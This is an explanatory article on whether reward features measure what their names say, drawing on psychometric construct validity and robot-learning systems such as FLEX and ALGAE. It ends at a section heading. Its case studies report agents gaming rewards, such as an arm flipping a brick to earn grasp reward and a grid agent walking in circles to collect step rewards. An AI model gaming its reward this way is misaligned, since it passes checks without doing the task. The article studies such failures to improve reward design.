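# Checking that reward features measure what their names say

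## What does it mean for a reward feature to measure what its name says?

A robot arm has to carry a bowling ball across a table, past a wineglass, a ceramic plate and a napkin. Its designers want the ball to stay clear of anything it could break, so they reward the arm for "distance from fragile objects". A program has to turn that phrase into a number. Only the number affects what the arm does; the phrase is just its label. If the program computes distance from glass and ignores ceramics, the label is wrong about the plate, and the software will not flag the error.

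Designers build rewards from named components like this one in robotics and in language model training, where a component might be called "polite tone". Whether the number matches the name is a measurement question that psychologists have argued over since the 1950s, because "intelligence" and "anxiety" are also names given to scores. They call a good match *construct validity*. The bowling ball example comes from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which introduced a robot-learning system named FLEX and tested it on a simulated arm. In that test, the wineglass and the plate were the fragile objects, and the napkin was a distractor.

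### A wrong weight and a wrong feature

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains an agent through rewards, a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, written τ, which is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Here that means every position of arm and ball between pick-up and put-down. The *reward* R is the number that training or planning pushes up. FLEX, like much work before it, builds the reward as a weighted sum:

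R(τ) = θᵀΦ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + θₖΦₖ(τ)

Each Φ is a *feature*, a number that a program computes from the trajectory, such as distance from fragile objects or time taken. Each θ is a *weight*, which sets how much that feature counts relative to the others. A reward can therefore have errors in its weights or in its features, and the two kinds of error need different fixes.

Suppose the program recognises glass but not ceramics, and scores a trajectory by the ball's closest approach to any object it recognises. Suppose also that path A passes 30 centimetres from the wineglass and 2 from the plate, while path B passes 30 from the wineglass and 25 from the plate. Both score 30 because the program ignores the plate. If the paths are alike in every other feature, then Φ(A) = Φ(B), so θᵀΦ(A) = θᵀΦ(B) for every θ, and no choice of weights will make the arm prefer B. If the problem were a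 wrong weight instead, the program would measure clearance from both objects correctly, but the designer would have weighted speed so heavily that the arm passes very close to them to save half a second. Raising the weight on distance would fix that.

A wrong feature and a weak weight can look the same, since the plate ends up broken either way. A designer who mistakes a wrong feature for a weak weight and raises the weight may even make things worse, because the arm then stays farther from the wineglass, possibly by swinging the ball over the plate.

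Learning the weights from people does not solve this problem. A standard method, which FLEX also uses, assumes that a person demonstrating the task produces trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(θᵀΦ(τ)), then looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations likely. This calculation takes Φ as given. When people steer round the plate, they are responding to something Φ has no feature for, so the method can account for their behaviour only by adjusting the weights on the features it has. Verbal corrections can also mix the two faults. "Stay even further away from the laptop" bears on both which objects matter and how much they matter, but according to its designers, FLEX uses only the part about which objects matter.

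### From phrase to score

Between the phrase and the number lie several decisions, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Stage | What it is | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | The words in the reward specification | "Distance from fragile objects" |
| Construct | The property people understand by the phrase, before anyone decides how to measure it | Clear space between whatever the robot is moving and things that a light knock would break |
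| Operational definition | The stated rule for turning the construct into a measurement | Shortest distance from gripper surface to any glass or ceramic object |
| Implementation | Whatever actually produces the number | Code that looks up object labels and positions and returns the smallest distance |
| Score | The number that enters the reward | 0.14 metres (invented) |

*Position* (2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. It describes much the same sequence, starting with a background concept, moving to a more exact "systematized" one, and then to instruments and measurements.

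The operational definition in the table mistakenly measures distance from the gripper. A bowling ball is more than 20 centimetres across, so it can knock over the wineglass while the gripper is still about 10 centimetres away. Debugging would not find this mistake, because the code may follow the definition perfectly even though the feature doesn't measure what its name says. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives a similar example from the laboratory. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the time since it last ate, but anyone who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will reject that definition because it leaves out how much energy the animal has spent.

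A reward feature can be implemented in three ways. A person can write the code by hand, or a language model can generate it, as in FLEX. A designer can train a model on examples, so that the rule is in the model's parameters and isn't written down. Or the designer can give a written criterion to a *judge*, a language model that scores an output or a trajectory against it. A criterion that is one item in a longer list is called a *rubric criterion*. With a judge, the phrase that names the feature may be most of the implementation, but the score still may not measure what the name says, because it depends on how that particular model responds to that particular wording.

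Ideas from psychology about measurement apply even to a physical quantity such as distance, because measuring it involves assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) shows this for a similar quantity, a person's height. Hair and shoes might count for somebody choosing a doorway, while sitting height may be the relevant figure for a wheelchair user. Similarly, the distance between a ball and a glass could be measured from the glass's rim, stem or centre. Calling the glass "fragile" adds a further assumption, since fragility can't be measured with a ruler. The paper is mainly about harder cases, such as the scores that US courts use for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and it brought the vocabulary of constructs and validity into machine learning. It argues that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operational definition as the same thing, and then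 can't notice when the two differ.

Many benchmarks are still published without evidence that they measure what they claim to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition.

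### Repeating a measurement is not checking it

Jacobs and Wallach write the n-th measurement of a person's height as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ is an error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. Otherwise, taking more measurements doesn't help. They cite a study in which men and women on dating websites both overstated their height, men by a larger amount, so averaging more profiles would still overestimate height.

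*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same thing, so it concerns the scatter of the errors. Construct validity concerns whether the number measures the right property. The program that ignores ceramics may be highly reliable, returning the same distance to the millimetre on every run, and still leave the plate in danger.

Reliability is usually easy to get from code but takes work to get from judges. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks for results that are stable over repeated runs and across prompts that mean the same thing, and cites a 2025 experiment in which changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" made models' moral judgments swing dramatically. A judge that unstable is of little use for measuring any construct, but stability alone doesn't show that a judge measures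 the intended one.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) puts reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, while validity shows in agreement between methods as different as possible. Running the distance program twice is at the reliability end of the scale, and comparing its output with a person's tape measurements is near the validity end.

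### What would make the score valid?

We can check a multiple-choice spelling test by dictating words and seeing who spells them correctly, but no outside criterion is good enough to define proneness to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for such cases. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation alone could mean the test measures either anxiety or academic ambition. So they added further findings. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

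The reasoning relies on what Cronbach and Meehl call a *nomological network*, a set of lawlike statements that tie the construct to other constructs and to things anyone can observe. In the network for the fragile-objects feature, the score should fall as the ball nears the wineglass and stay the same as it nears the napkin. The score should also rank scenes roughly as a person with a tape measure would, and trajectories with low scores should end in breakages more often. If one of these predictions fails, the fault may lie in the feature, the network (perhaps the arm moves so slowly that nothing breaks on contact), or the experiment.

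Cronbach and Meehl did not expect this evidence to yield a single coefficient. They usually hoped for a range at best. For example, if creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which puts that share between 36% and 84%.

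Later psychologists disagreed about what kind of thing can be valid. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), held that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, not to the test itself. For example, the program that ignores ceramics is a good measure of "distance from glassware" but a poor measure of "distance from fragile objects", though its code is the same in both cases. Messick said his principles also cover scores that measure objects and environments, not only people.

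On this view, the designers would have to state how they interpret the score and how they plan to use it, then gather evidence against two threats. In *construct underrepresentation*, the measurement leaves out part of the construct, as when ceramics are missing. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something outside the construct affects the score, as when a trained model responds to shine and gives a steel bowl the same score as a crystal one. Messick also wanted the consequences of using a score examined, but he distinguished harm caused by bad measurement from harm that follows from accurate measurement, which is a matter of policy. This distinction is close to the one between features and weights. If an arm measures clearance perfectly and therefore never clears a table full of glasses, the problem is in its weights.

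Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this far too complicated. They held that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the score. They considered correlations with other measures irrelevant and argued that researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the score.

The fragile-objects feature meets the first condition, because some things do break under a light knock and an engineer can find out at what force. It is harder to show that "polite tone" meets it. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argued that a test can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, which is roughly the view that the unobservable things scientists posit really exist. The program fails the second condition. The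 plate's position would have to affect the score through the camera, the object detector and the distance calculation, but moving the plate towards the ball's path while leaving everything else alone does not change the score. Yet if plates had always stood next to wineglasses in earlier scenes, the score would have correlated almost perfectly with the true clearance. Trained models are especially prone to this because, as Schlangen (2023) pointed out in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, machine learning is very good at finding predictors that raise performance, whether or not they are related to the construct.

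The causal condition is very hard to test in psychology, because psychologists can seldom change a person's intelligence to see how the test score responds. It is easy to test for many reward features, since a roboticist can simply move the plate, and it would be odd not to do so. But the two conditions are weak on their own. A score that falls slightly as the ball approaches the plate but changes greatly with the lighting satisfies both. A designer also needs to know how much of the score comes from other sources, and Messick's two threats are a better guide to that. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) treats validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower. The professional standards for psychological and educational testing are similar. Their opening definition, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), describes validity as the degree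 to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, object that such definitions combine three separate questions, about truth, evidence and justified use. For the robot, these would be whether clearance from breakable things causes changes in the score, what evidence there is for this, and whether the arm should earn reward for that clearance. They are right that a good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. But a designer cannot inspect the truth directly and has to decide on evidence. A workable definition of construct validity is therefore the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measurement as a measurement of its construct. Evidence that the property causes changes in the score should count heavily.

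Jacobs and Wallach borrowed the traditional names for such evidence from the social sciences, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models as judges. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct, such as the program and the tape measure. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measurement is distinct from measurements of other constructs. A fragile-objects score that followed distance from the table's edge just as closely would lack it. *Predictive validity* is how well a measurement forecasts a later outcome it should forecast, in this case breakages.

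Psychologists developed these ideas for scores that people interpret, as when a clinician draws a conclusion from an anxiety score. A reward feature is also a training target. Training pushes it up over thousands of trajectories, and evidence from ordinary trajectories may not cover the ones the arm ends up with. The closest parallel in the older literature is coaching for mental tests. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychometrician Gulliksen, reasoned that if coaching improves a pupil's intellectual functioning in school, then a test whose scores rise with it has validity as a measure of that functioning, but if coaching improves only test-taking, the test has little validity. Similarly, training an arm on a feature may keep the ball farther from the plate, or it may only raise the feature's value.

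## How does a phrase become a number, and where do errors enter?

Engineers used to write by hand the program that computes a feature such as "distance from fragile objects". A language model can now write it in seconds, and some robot-learning systems add features this way while the robot is in use. Two of these systems, ALGAE from 2024 and FLEX from October 2026, ask a language model to name a feature and then to write code for it. The name can be wrong, and the code may not match it.

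### Naming a feature, then writing its code

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, built ALGAE for cases where a designer has left out a feature that matters. It starts from a person's demonstration of the task and repeats five steps:

1. The robot works out its best trajectory under the features and weights it has so far.
2. A language model receives that trajectory and the demonstration as lists of positions, with a description of the task and the scene. The prompt asks for the one feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
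3. The language model writes code that computes this feature from the raw positions.
4. The program adds the feature to the list and refits all the weights to the demonstration, with the same exp(θᵀΦ(τ)) assumption that FLEX uses.
5. The robot works out its new best trajectory. If this is close enough to the demonstration, the procedure ends.

Suppose the demonstrator steers the bowling ball round the plate and the robot does not. The two paths differ in their distance from the plate, but probably also in length, height and distance from the napkin. The trajectories alone don't show which difference mattered to the demonstrator. ALGAE relies on the language model's common sense to choose, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where that common sense agrees with what the demonstrator wants.

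Each learned reward was scored by the behaviour it produced, from 0 for the worst trajectory under the true reward to 1 for the best. In small grid worlds where the robot had to avoid a stove or lava, ALGAE scored 1.00 even after the objects had moved. On a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee, it scored 0.93 when the missing feature was distance from a laptop, but only 0.53 when it was distance from a person. The second score was no better than that of a baseline in which the language model wrote the features and weights without seeing a demonstration.

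The last step needs a definition of "close enough". In the simulated experiments, the program stopped when the two trajectories differed by less than a threshold on the true features, which the experimenters had used to define the task. Real users don't have a list of the true features, and wouldn't need ALGAE if they did. Peng and colleagues name this as a limitation, and say that ideally a person would judge the robot's behaviour.

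FLEX relies on a person's judgment from the start. The person watches the robot's path and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model edits the list of features in three operations. In ADD, the model checks whether the existing features cover the correction and, if they don't, names a new one and writes its code. In GENERALIZE, it infers the purpose of the correction and widens any feature that is too narrow for it, so "distance from laptop" becomes "distance from electronic devices". In MASK, it goes through the features one at a time and drops those irrelevant to the task. If someone tells the robot to mind the wineglass, the model should create a wineglass feature in ADD and then widen it to "distance from fragile objects" in GENERALIZE.

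FLEX's designers tested whether it needs all three operations, using seven grid-world scenarios that required different combinations. In scenarios that required all three, FLEX scored 0.99 on the same kind of scale. ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 0.69, and a single prompt that asked for a whole new list scored 0.78. The designers then tested three tasks on a simulated arm: the bowling ball among fragile objects, a full coffee cup among electronic devices, and a lit candle among flammable things. Each task ran through five corrections, with the objects changing in between. Averaged over the three tasks, FLEX recovered the true reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people who tried the system in simulation rated it above ALGAE for task performance and for understanding what they wanted, but the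 difference in ease of use was not significant.

The designers also ran each operation on its own in 105 grid-world trials. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of them, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. Both ALGAE and FLEX used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably do better. But a real kitchen is harder than these grid worlds, which held at most three objects besides the goal, each with its properties already written down.

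### What do these systems check?

A person watching FLEX's arm is checking its behaviour, which can be good even when a feature is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a scene in which a phone overlaps with a laptop, and the robot has a feature for the laptop but none for the phone. By avoiding the laptop, the arm also avoids the phone, so the person sees nothing to correct. In the next scene the laptop is gone, and the arm no longer avoids the phone.

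Automatic checks vary widely in what they compare the code with. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, including several in which a language model writes the scoring code. In one of these, Eureka, a language model writes candidate reward functions from the simulator's code and a task description. Eureka trains a policy with each candidate, ranks the candidates by how well their policies do on the simulator's measure of success, varies the best one and repeats. That ranking tests the code against the task. Code-as-Monitor, which generates code to spot a robot's failures as they happen, tests only that the code runs. ReKep, which turns a goal into geometric constraints on points of objects, doesn't check those constraints against the task either.

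Eureka's test is the best of these, but it needs a trustworthy measure of success, and it judges the reward as a whole. If success means only that the ball reaches the far side of the table, a reward that ignores ceramics can rank first, because broken plates don't count against it. A simulator that counted breakages would expose the error if some of its scenes contained plates. The measure of success can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues note that benchmarks report robots' success rates but much less often report the error rate of the success check.

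Another option is to check that the values fall in a sensible range. *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for rewards that train an agent to design game levels. Before training, an agent acting at random completes one episode, and the language model adjusts the reward function if the mean and variance of the rewards differ from what was intended. This can catch a reward that is always zero or far too large, but not a program that ignores ceramics, because its distances still look normal. In the paper's tests, the range check alone raised average scores from near zero to about 0.16 out of 1 under two prompting methods and didn't help under another. With feedback on the finished levels as well, scores reached 0.28 to 0.42.

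Baek and colleagues also tried letting the language model grade the levels. When a fixed test of the levels guided the search for better rewards, feedback raised scores from 0.001 to 0.163 with one search method and from 0.053 to 0.142 with another. When the model's own ratings guided the search, feedback lowered them from 0.261 to 0.050 and from 0.125 to 0.069. The model was again GPT-4o, and newer models may well grade more accurately. But a model that misunderstands a phrase when writing the code is likely to misunderstand it again when checking the result.

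### Following one feature through its code

FLEX's prompt includes a sample program for "distance to book", which the language model is meant to imitate. With "fragile" in place of "book", the sample computes

Φ(τ) = (1 / max(1, n)) Σⱼ Σₜ max(0, 0.4 − dⱼ(t))

Here n is the number of objects labelled fragile, and dⱼ(t) is the horizontal distance in metres between the end of the arm and object j at time step t. The program measures how far the arm has come inside a circle of 40 centimetres around each object, adds this up over the 21 time steps of the trajectory, and averages over the objects. The program is sensible, but almost every part of it involves a choice that could have gone wrong. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

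The program identifies fragile objects by looking for the word "fragile" among the properties listed for each object. In FLEX's simulator, those lists already exist. The sample scene describes a bowl as wooden, lightweight, round and dishware. The search would miss a plate listed only as ceramic and dishware. It can also include objects it shouldn't. One of ALGAE's prompts describes the coffee cup in the robot's grip as fragile, so a program that looked for every fragile object in that scene could include the cup, whose distance from the arm would be about zero wherever the arm went.

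Then the robot has to detect the objects. A simulator has their exact positions, but a real robot depends on cameras and vision models. In ALGAE's experiments with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the list of objects came from image segmentation and captioning. If a captioning model mistook the plate for a lid, the plate would be missing from the distance code's input, even if the code itself were correct.

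Like the definition that measured from the gripper, the sample ignores the size of the ball. It also ignores the plate's size, because it treats each object's position as a single point.

The sample also ignores height. That is right for coffee near a laptop, because spilled coffee falls, and Peng and colleagues defined their laptop feature by horizontal distance so that the cup would not pass over the laptop. For a bowling ball half a metre above a wineglass, ignoring height is right if the designer is worried about the arm dropping the ball, but wrong if the worry is a collision. The phrase "distance from fragile objects" covers both. Horizontal distance is never greater than full distance, so wrongly ignoring height makes the arm too cautious, and it takes an unnecessary detour.

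Averaging is riskier, and the prompts of both systems ask for the average distance when a scene has several objects of one type. Suppose path A passes 2 centimetres from the plate and 98 from the wineglass, while path B passes 30 from the plate and 60 from the wineglass. The averages are 50 and 45, so A looks safer even though the ball almost hits the plate. FLEX's sample avoids this mistake because objects more than 40 centimetres away add nothing, but averaging still shrinks the penalty for a near miss as distant fragile objects are added. One time step at 5 centimetres from a plate adds 0.35 to the feature if the plate is the only fragile object, but only 0.35 / 7 = 0.05 if there are also six wineglasses more than 40 centimetres away.

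Summing over time has a similar effect. A ball that passes an object at 30, 2 and 30 centimetres in successive time steps scores 0.10 + 0.38 + 0.10 = 0.58, while one that stays at a harmless 30 centimetres for ten time steps scores 1.00. Taking the smallest distance over all objects and times would rank both pairs of paths correctly. But a minimum depends on a single reading, so one false detection in one camera frame could set the score for the whole trajectory.

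An error in units would make the feature useless without stopping the program. If positions arrived in centimetres, an object 15 centimetres away would have d = 15, outside a margin of 0.4. The feature would be zero unless the arm came within 4 millimetres of something.

The sign is easy to get wrong because the sample function is called a distance, but its value rises as the arm gets closer. FLEX's sample for grid worlds has almost the same name and adds up distances capped at 3 squares, so its value rises as the robot moves away. This does little harm within FLEX, because FLEX fits the weights to demonstrations and can make them negative. But a designer who reused the arm's feature elsewhere, and gave it a positive weight because it was called a distance, would reward the arm for approaching the wineglass.

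Finally, the program has to return something when it finds no fragile object. The sample for the arm returns 0, which is also its value for a path that stays more than 40 centimetres from everything, so a failed detection gets the same score as perfect safety. The grid-world sample divides zero by zero in this situation and returns "not a number", which is better because somebody is more likely to notice it.

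### What goes wrong in generated rewards?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied such errors mainly in MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles in which an agent might have to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An agent exploring at random seldom finishes, so they had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write functions that reward the agent for useful intermediate steps. Two kinds of failure recurred. In *reward flooding*, small rewards at every step together outweigh the reward for finishing. In *semantic or API misunderstanding*, the code misuses the interface through which it reads the environment. A rarer failure was a bonus too small to have any effect.

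One reward function for the key-and-door puzzle gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to collect plenty of reward by walking in circles, and it solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The program counted forward steps accurately. If this reward was meant to encourage progress, the mistake was in the operational definition, because an agent walking in a circle takes forward steps without making progress. A smaller weight would have limited the damage, but the feature would still have counted steps.

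The interface errors are closer to simple slips. MiniGrid numbers its seven actions, and some functions matched the numbers to the wrong actions. If a bonus for opening doors checked for the number that means "drop" instead of "toggle", it would reward the agent for dropping things. Wang and colleagues ran every function on dummy inputs before using it, but such a test wouldn't catch a swapped number, because both numbers are valid. They then wrote a fuller prompt that described all seven actions and every available field. With this prompt, none of the functions they evaluated used an invalid action number or an undocumented field. An automatic check for invalid numbers would also miss a swap, though a full description makes swaps less likely.

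A model can write very different programs from the same description. On the larger key-and-door puzzle, Wang and colleagues trained agents on ten functions that the model had written from one description, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. When they trained ten times on one function, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A good result with one generated function is therefore weak evidence that another will work, so each function needs its own test.

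They also tried to detect bad functions automatically. One rule raised a warning when the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the language model then revised the function. This rule works only with a measure of success that doesn't come from the reward. Tasks where a simulated body had to run or hop had no such measure, so the software recorded zero successes however well the agent ran. The warning appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing working parts of the reward.

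Much of the benefit of revision seems to have come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong. On another key puzzle, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when the model revised its function using only the training results. Giving the model a fixed list of common failures raised that to 70.7%. Warnings about the particular function brought it to 86.7%, but the further gain was too uncertain to rely on. When the first attempt also had the list and the full description of the interface, revision gave no statistically significant gain in any of the six comparisons. Better models also helped. With the fuller prompt, Claude Opus 5 averaged 91.1% on the larger key-and-door puzzle at the first attempt, against 79.2% for Haiku 4.5.

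### Learned classifiers and written criteria

Some features have no readable code. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues) specifies tasks as combinations of symbols such as "the robot is holding the red block". An ideal labelling function L* would identify which symbols are true in each state of the world. The agent has no access to L*, so the method trains a classifier L̂ on labelled examples and computes the agent's reward from L̂. With 350 labelled trajectories in a simulated manipulation task, agents learned complex behaviours, including some absent from the examples.

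While the agent trains, nothing compares L̂ with L*. If the examples contained no ceramics, L̂ might classify a ball beside a plate as not near anything fragile, and the agent would be rewarded on that basis. Combining symbols can also compound the errors. If a task depends on three symbols, and the classifier gets each one right 95% of the time with independent errors, it gets all three right only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time.

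When a judge scores the feature, the written criterion takes the place of the code. Psychologists use the term *content validity* for the degree to which the items in a test are relevant to the construct and cover all of it. A designer can examine this before any judge has scored anything. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, do so with a formula that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. A panel of N experts marks each criterion as essential or not, and if nₑ of them call it essential, its content validity ratio is

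CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone finds the criterion essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if nobody does. If four experts out of five consider "the ball stays clear of glassware" essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. But the panel votes only on criteria already in the rubric, so the ratios can be high even if no criterion mentions ceramics. When Aich and colleagues deleted criteria from good rubrics, the average ratio held steady. To find gaps, a designer has to list the task's requirements and check that a criterion covers each one. Aich and colleagues automate a version of this by comparing the rubric with a list of the task's objectives.

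They describe nine ways in which a rubric can fail. Three make scores inconsistent: vague words such as "clear", facts to verify without a source, and several requirements bundled into one item. The other six concern content. A rubric can omit a requirement, demand more than the task does, count the same thing twice, test the wrong objective, reward something easy to inflate, or weight its items wrongly. One of their examples awards five points for at least ten pros and five for at least ten cons, without checking whether any are relevant.

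Of the 48 expert-written rubrics that could be scored, 10 tended to give more weight to criteria that a panel considered less essential. GPT-5.5 played all five expert roles on the panel, so this shows disagreement between the human rubric writers and a language model, and the writers may sometimes have been right. Content validity also concerns only the rubric's text, so a judge can still misread a criterion that covers its construct perfectly.

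### Why not just read the code?

A designer can find most of the faults in the running example by reading about ten lines of Python, and could reasonably ask why anyone needs psychological measurement to find them. Reading the code is quick and should come first, but how much it catches depends on the error.

| Source of error | Visible in the code? | What the reader also has to know |
|---|---|---|
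| Which objects count as fragile | Partly: the search word is there | How the objects are labelled, and what really breaks |
| Whether the robot detects them | No | How the vision system performs on real scenes |
| Centre or surface | Yes | How big the ball and the objects are |
| Horizontal or full distance | Yes | Whether the ball may pass overhead |
| Average, sum or minimum | Yes | Whether one near miss matters more than a long, safe approach |
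| Units | Partly: the constants are there | The units of the incoming positions |
| Sign | Yes | The sign of the weight |
| Value when nothing is found | Yes | How often the detector misses something |

A careful reader could catch five of the eight errors from the code, and two more by looking at the input data. The reader still needs a clear idea of what the feature is meant to measure, because the code shows that the program takes an average but not that averaging is wrong for wineglasses.

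Careful readers also miss faults. Aich and colleagues planted faults in rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name each fault or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound, and it missed all 60 cases in which a criterion asked for facts to be verified without saying how. A simple statistical classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified 75.0% of the planted faults. But the classifier had an advantage, because it was given the change in each measurement from the sound version of the same rubric, while the language model saw only one version. The results also may not carry over to code, since programmers may be better at spotting a wrong sign than a vague criterion. Still, the model's low score is a reason not to rely on a single reading by a person or a model.

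In a system like FLEX, there may be nobody to read the code. A new feature appears seconds after a user types a sentence, and five of the twelve people in its study had little or no experience with robots. Another language model could review the code at that point, and probably should. It could confirm that the program returns 0 when it finds nothing fragile, but it could not determine how often the program will fail to detect a plate that is on the table.

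## In which cases did a named feature measure something else unnoticed?

A feature can pass every check its designers thought of and still measure something other than what its name says. The seven cases below date from 2016 to 2026 and involve robots, games, a traffic simulator and commercial language models. Some of the features had an *initial fault*, meaning that they scored ordinary behaviour wrongly before training began. Others had a *gap opened by optimisation*, meaning that they scored ordinary behaviour reasonably well until training produced unusual behaviour that they scored wrongly. Either can lead to *silent divergence*, in which the score diverges from the construct without an error message or a fall in reward.

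### An overturned brick

In 2017, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). An arm that moves at random almost never manages this, so they added rewards for steps along the way: 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the grounds that this "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Whether that is true depends on which point of the brick the program measures. One version measured the underside, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020). The arm learned to flip the brick upside down, which put the underside on top and earned the reward without a grasp.

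The mistake did not show in the total reward, because an arm that flips bricks collects the same grasping reward as an arm that grasps them. Popov and colleagues show the flip in a video, and they probably found it by watching the arm. They report it in half a sentence, next to two other failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it never stacked the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In that last case the feature measured grasping correctly and the fault was in how the rewards were combined, although the failure looks similar from outside.

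### Connect Four moves with the wrong sign

Nobody can read thousands of stored scores at a glance, whereas anyone watching the arm could see a flipped brick. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) studied agents learning Connect Four, a game in which players drop pieces into columns to get four in a row. A language model had scored 9,954 moves in advance, giving good moves positive scores and bad moves negative ones. During training, a program looked up each move and added any stored score to the reward for winning.

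All 9,954 entries passed structural checks, which test whether the records are intact. Luan and colleagues then checked the scores against a program that applies the rules of the game. To pass, a good move needed a score above zero, a bad move a score below zero, and a neutral move a score within 0.2 of zero. Only 7,942 scores (79.79%) passed. Under different thresholds, which allowed neutral moves to score up to 0.6 either side of zero, 86% passed.

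The worst mistakes were positive scores for losing moves. The language model gave them to 556 of the 3,444 avoidable errors, in which the player missed an immediate win or let the opponent win next turn when a safer move was available. It also gave them to 52 of the 471 forced losses, in which the opponent could win next turn whatever the player did. Rewarding avoidable errors encourages blunders. The forced losses matter less because the player had no better move, though rewarding them could make an agent more likely to enter such positions.

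In a test on 80 pairs of moves before training, the language model scored the better move higher in more than 90% of the pairs it managed to score. This looked reassuring, but the test checked only which move scored higher. A model can pass it by giving a good move 0.7 and a blunder 0.4 (invented numbers), and the blunder then earns a positive reward in training.

The fault did not show in the agents' results either. When Luan and colleagues replayed the trained agents under equal conditions, conventional agents won 133 of 200 games both with and without the stored scores. Agents built on a language model won 125 with them and 131 without. In one batch of training runs, the difference between these language-model agents ranged from 17 percentage points in one direction to 17 in the other, enough noise to hide considerable damage. The program also found a stored score for only 34% to 43% of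 the moves it looked up in the first batch of training runs.

The program that supplied the reference answers was wrong at first. It counted a move as a block if the piece went into a column where the opponent was about to win, without checking the board afterwards. The opponent could still win if they had a second winning column, or if the blocking piece let their next piece land in a winning position above it. A review of ten cases by hand exposed the error. In two of them, the program had scored the move +0.3 as a block, while the language model had correctly scored it −0.9. The language model's written criterion already required a block to remove the threat, so it matched the intended meaning of the feature more closely than the program did.

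The corrected program, which tries every possible reply, showed that 149 of the supposed blocks were forced losses. The stored scores didn't change, but 135 that had been judged wrong were now judged right, and 60 that had been judged right were now judged wrong. Overall agreement rose only from 79.03% to 79.79%, so the fault in the reference was almost impossible to detect from the total. A later review of 60 positions also found that the annotator's instructions put successful blocks ahead of missed wins, while the reference did the reverse. As a result, five moves that both blocked successfully and missed a win got opposite labels from the annotator and the reference.

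In a separate experiment, the agents' win rate depended heavily on the sign of a reward. Agents rewarded only for winning won 57.2% of their games. Adding a rule-based reward for each move lowered this to 46.7% with the intended sign and to 2.8% with the sign reversed. The experiment did not use the language model's scores, so it does not show how much damage the 608 positive scores for losing moves did.

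### Extra reward for goblins

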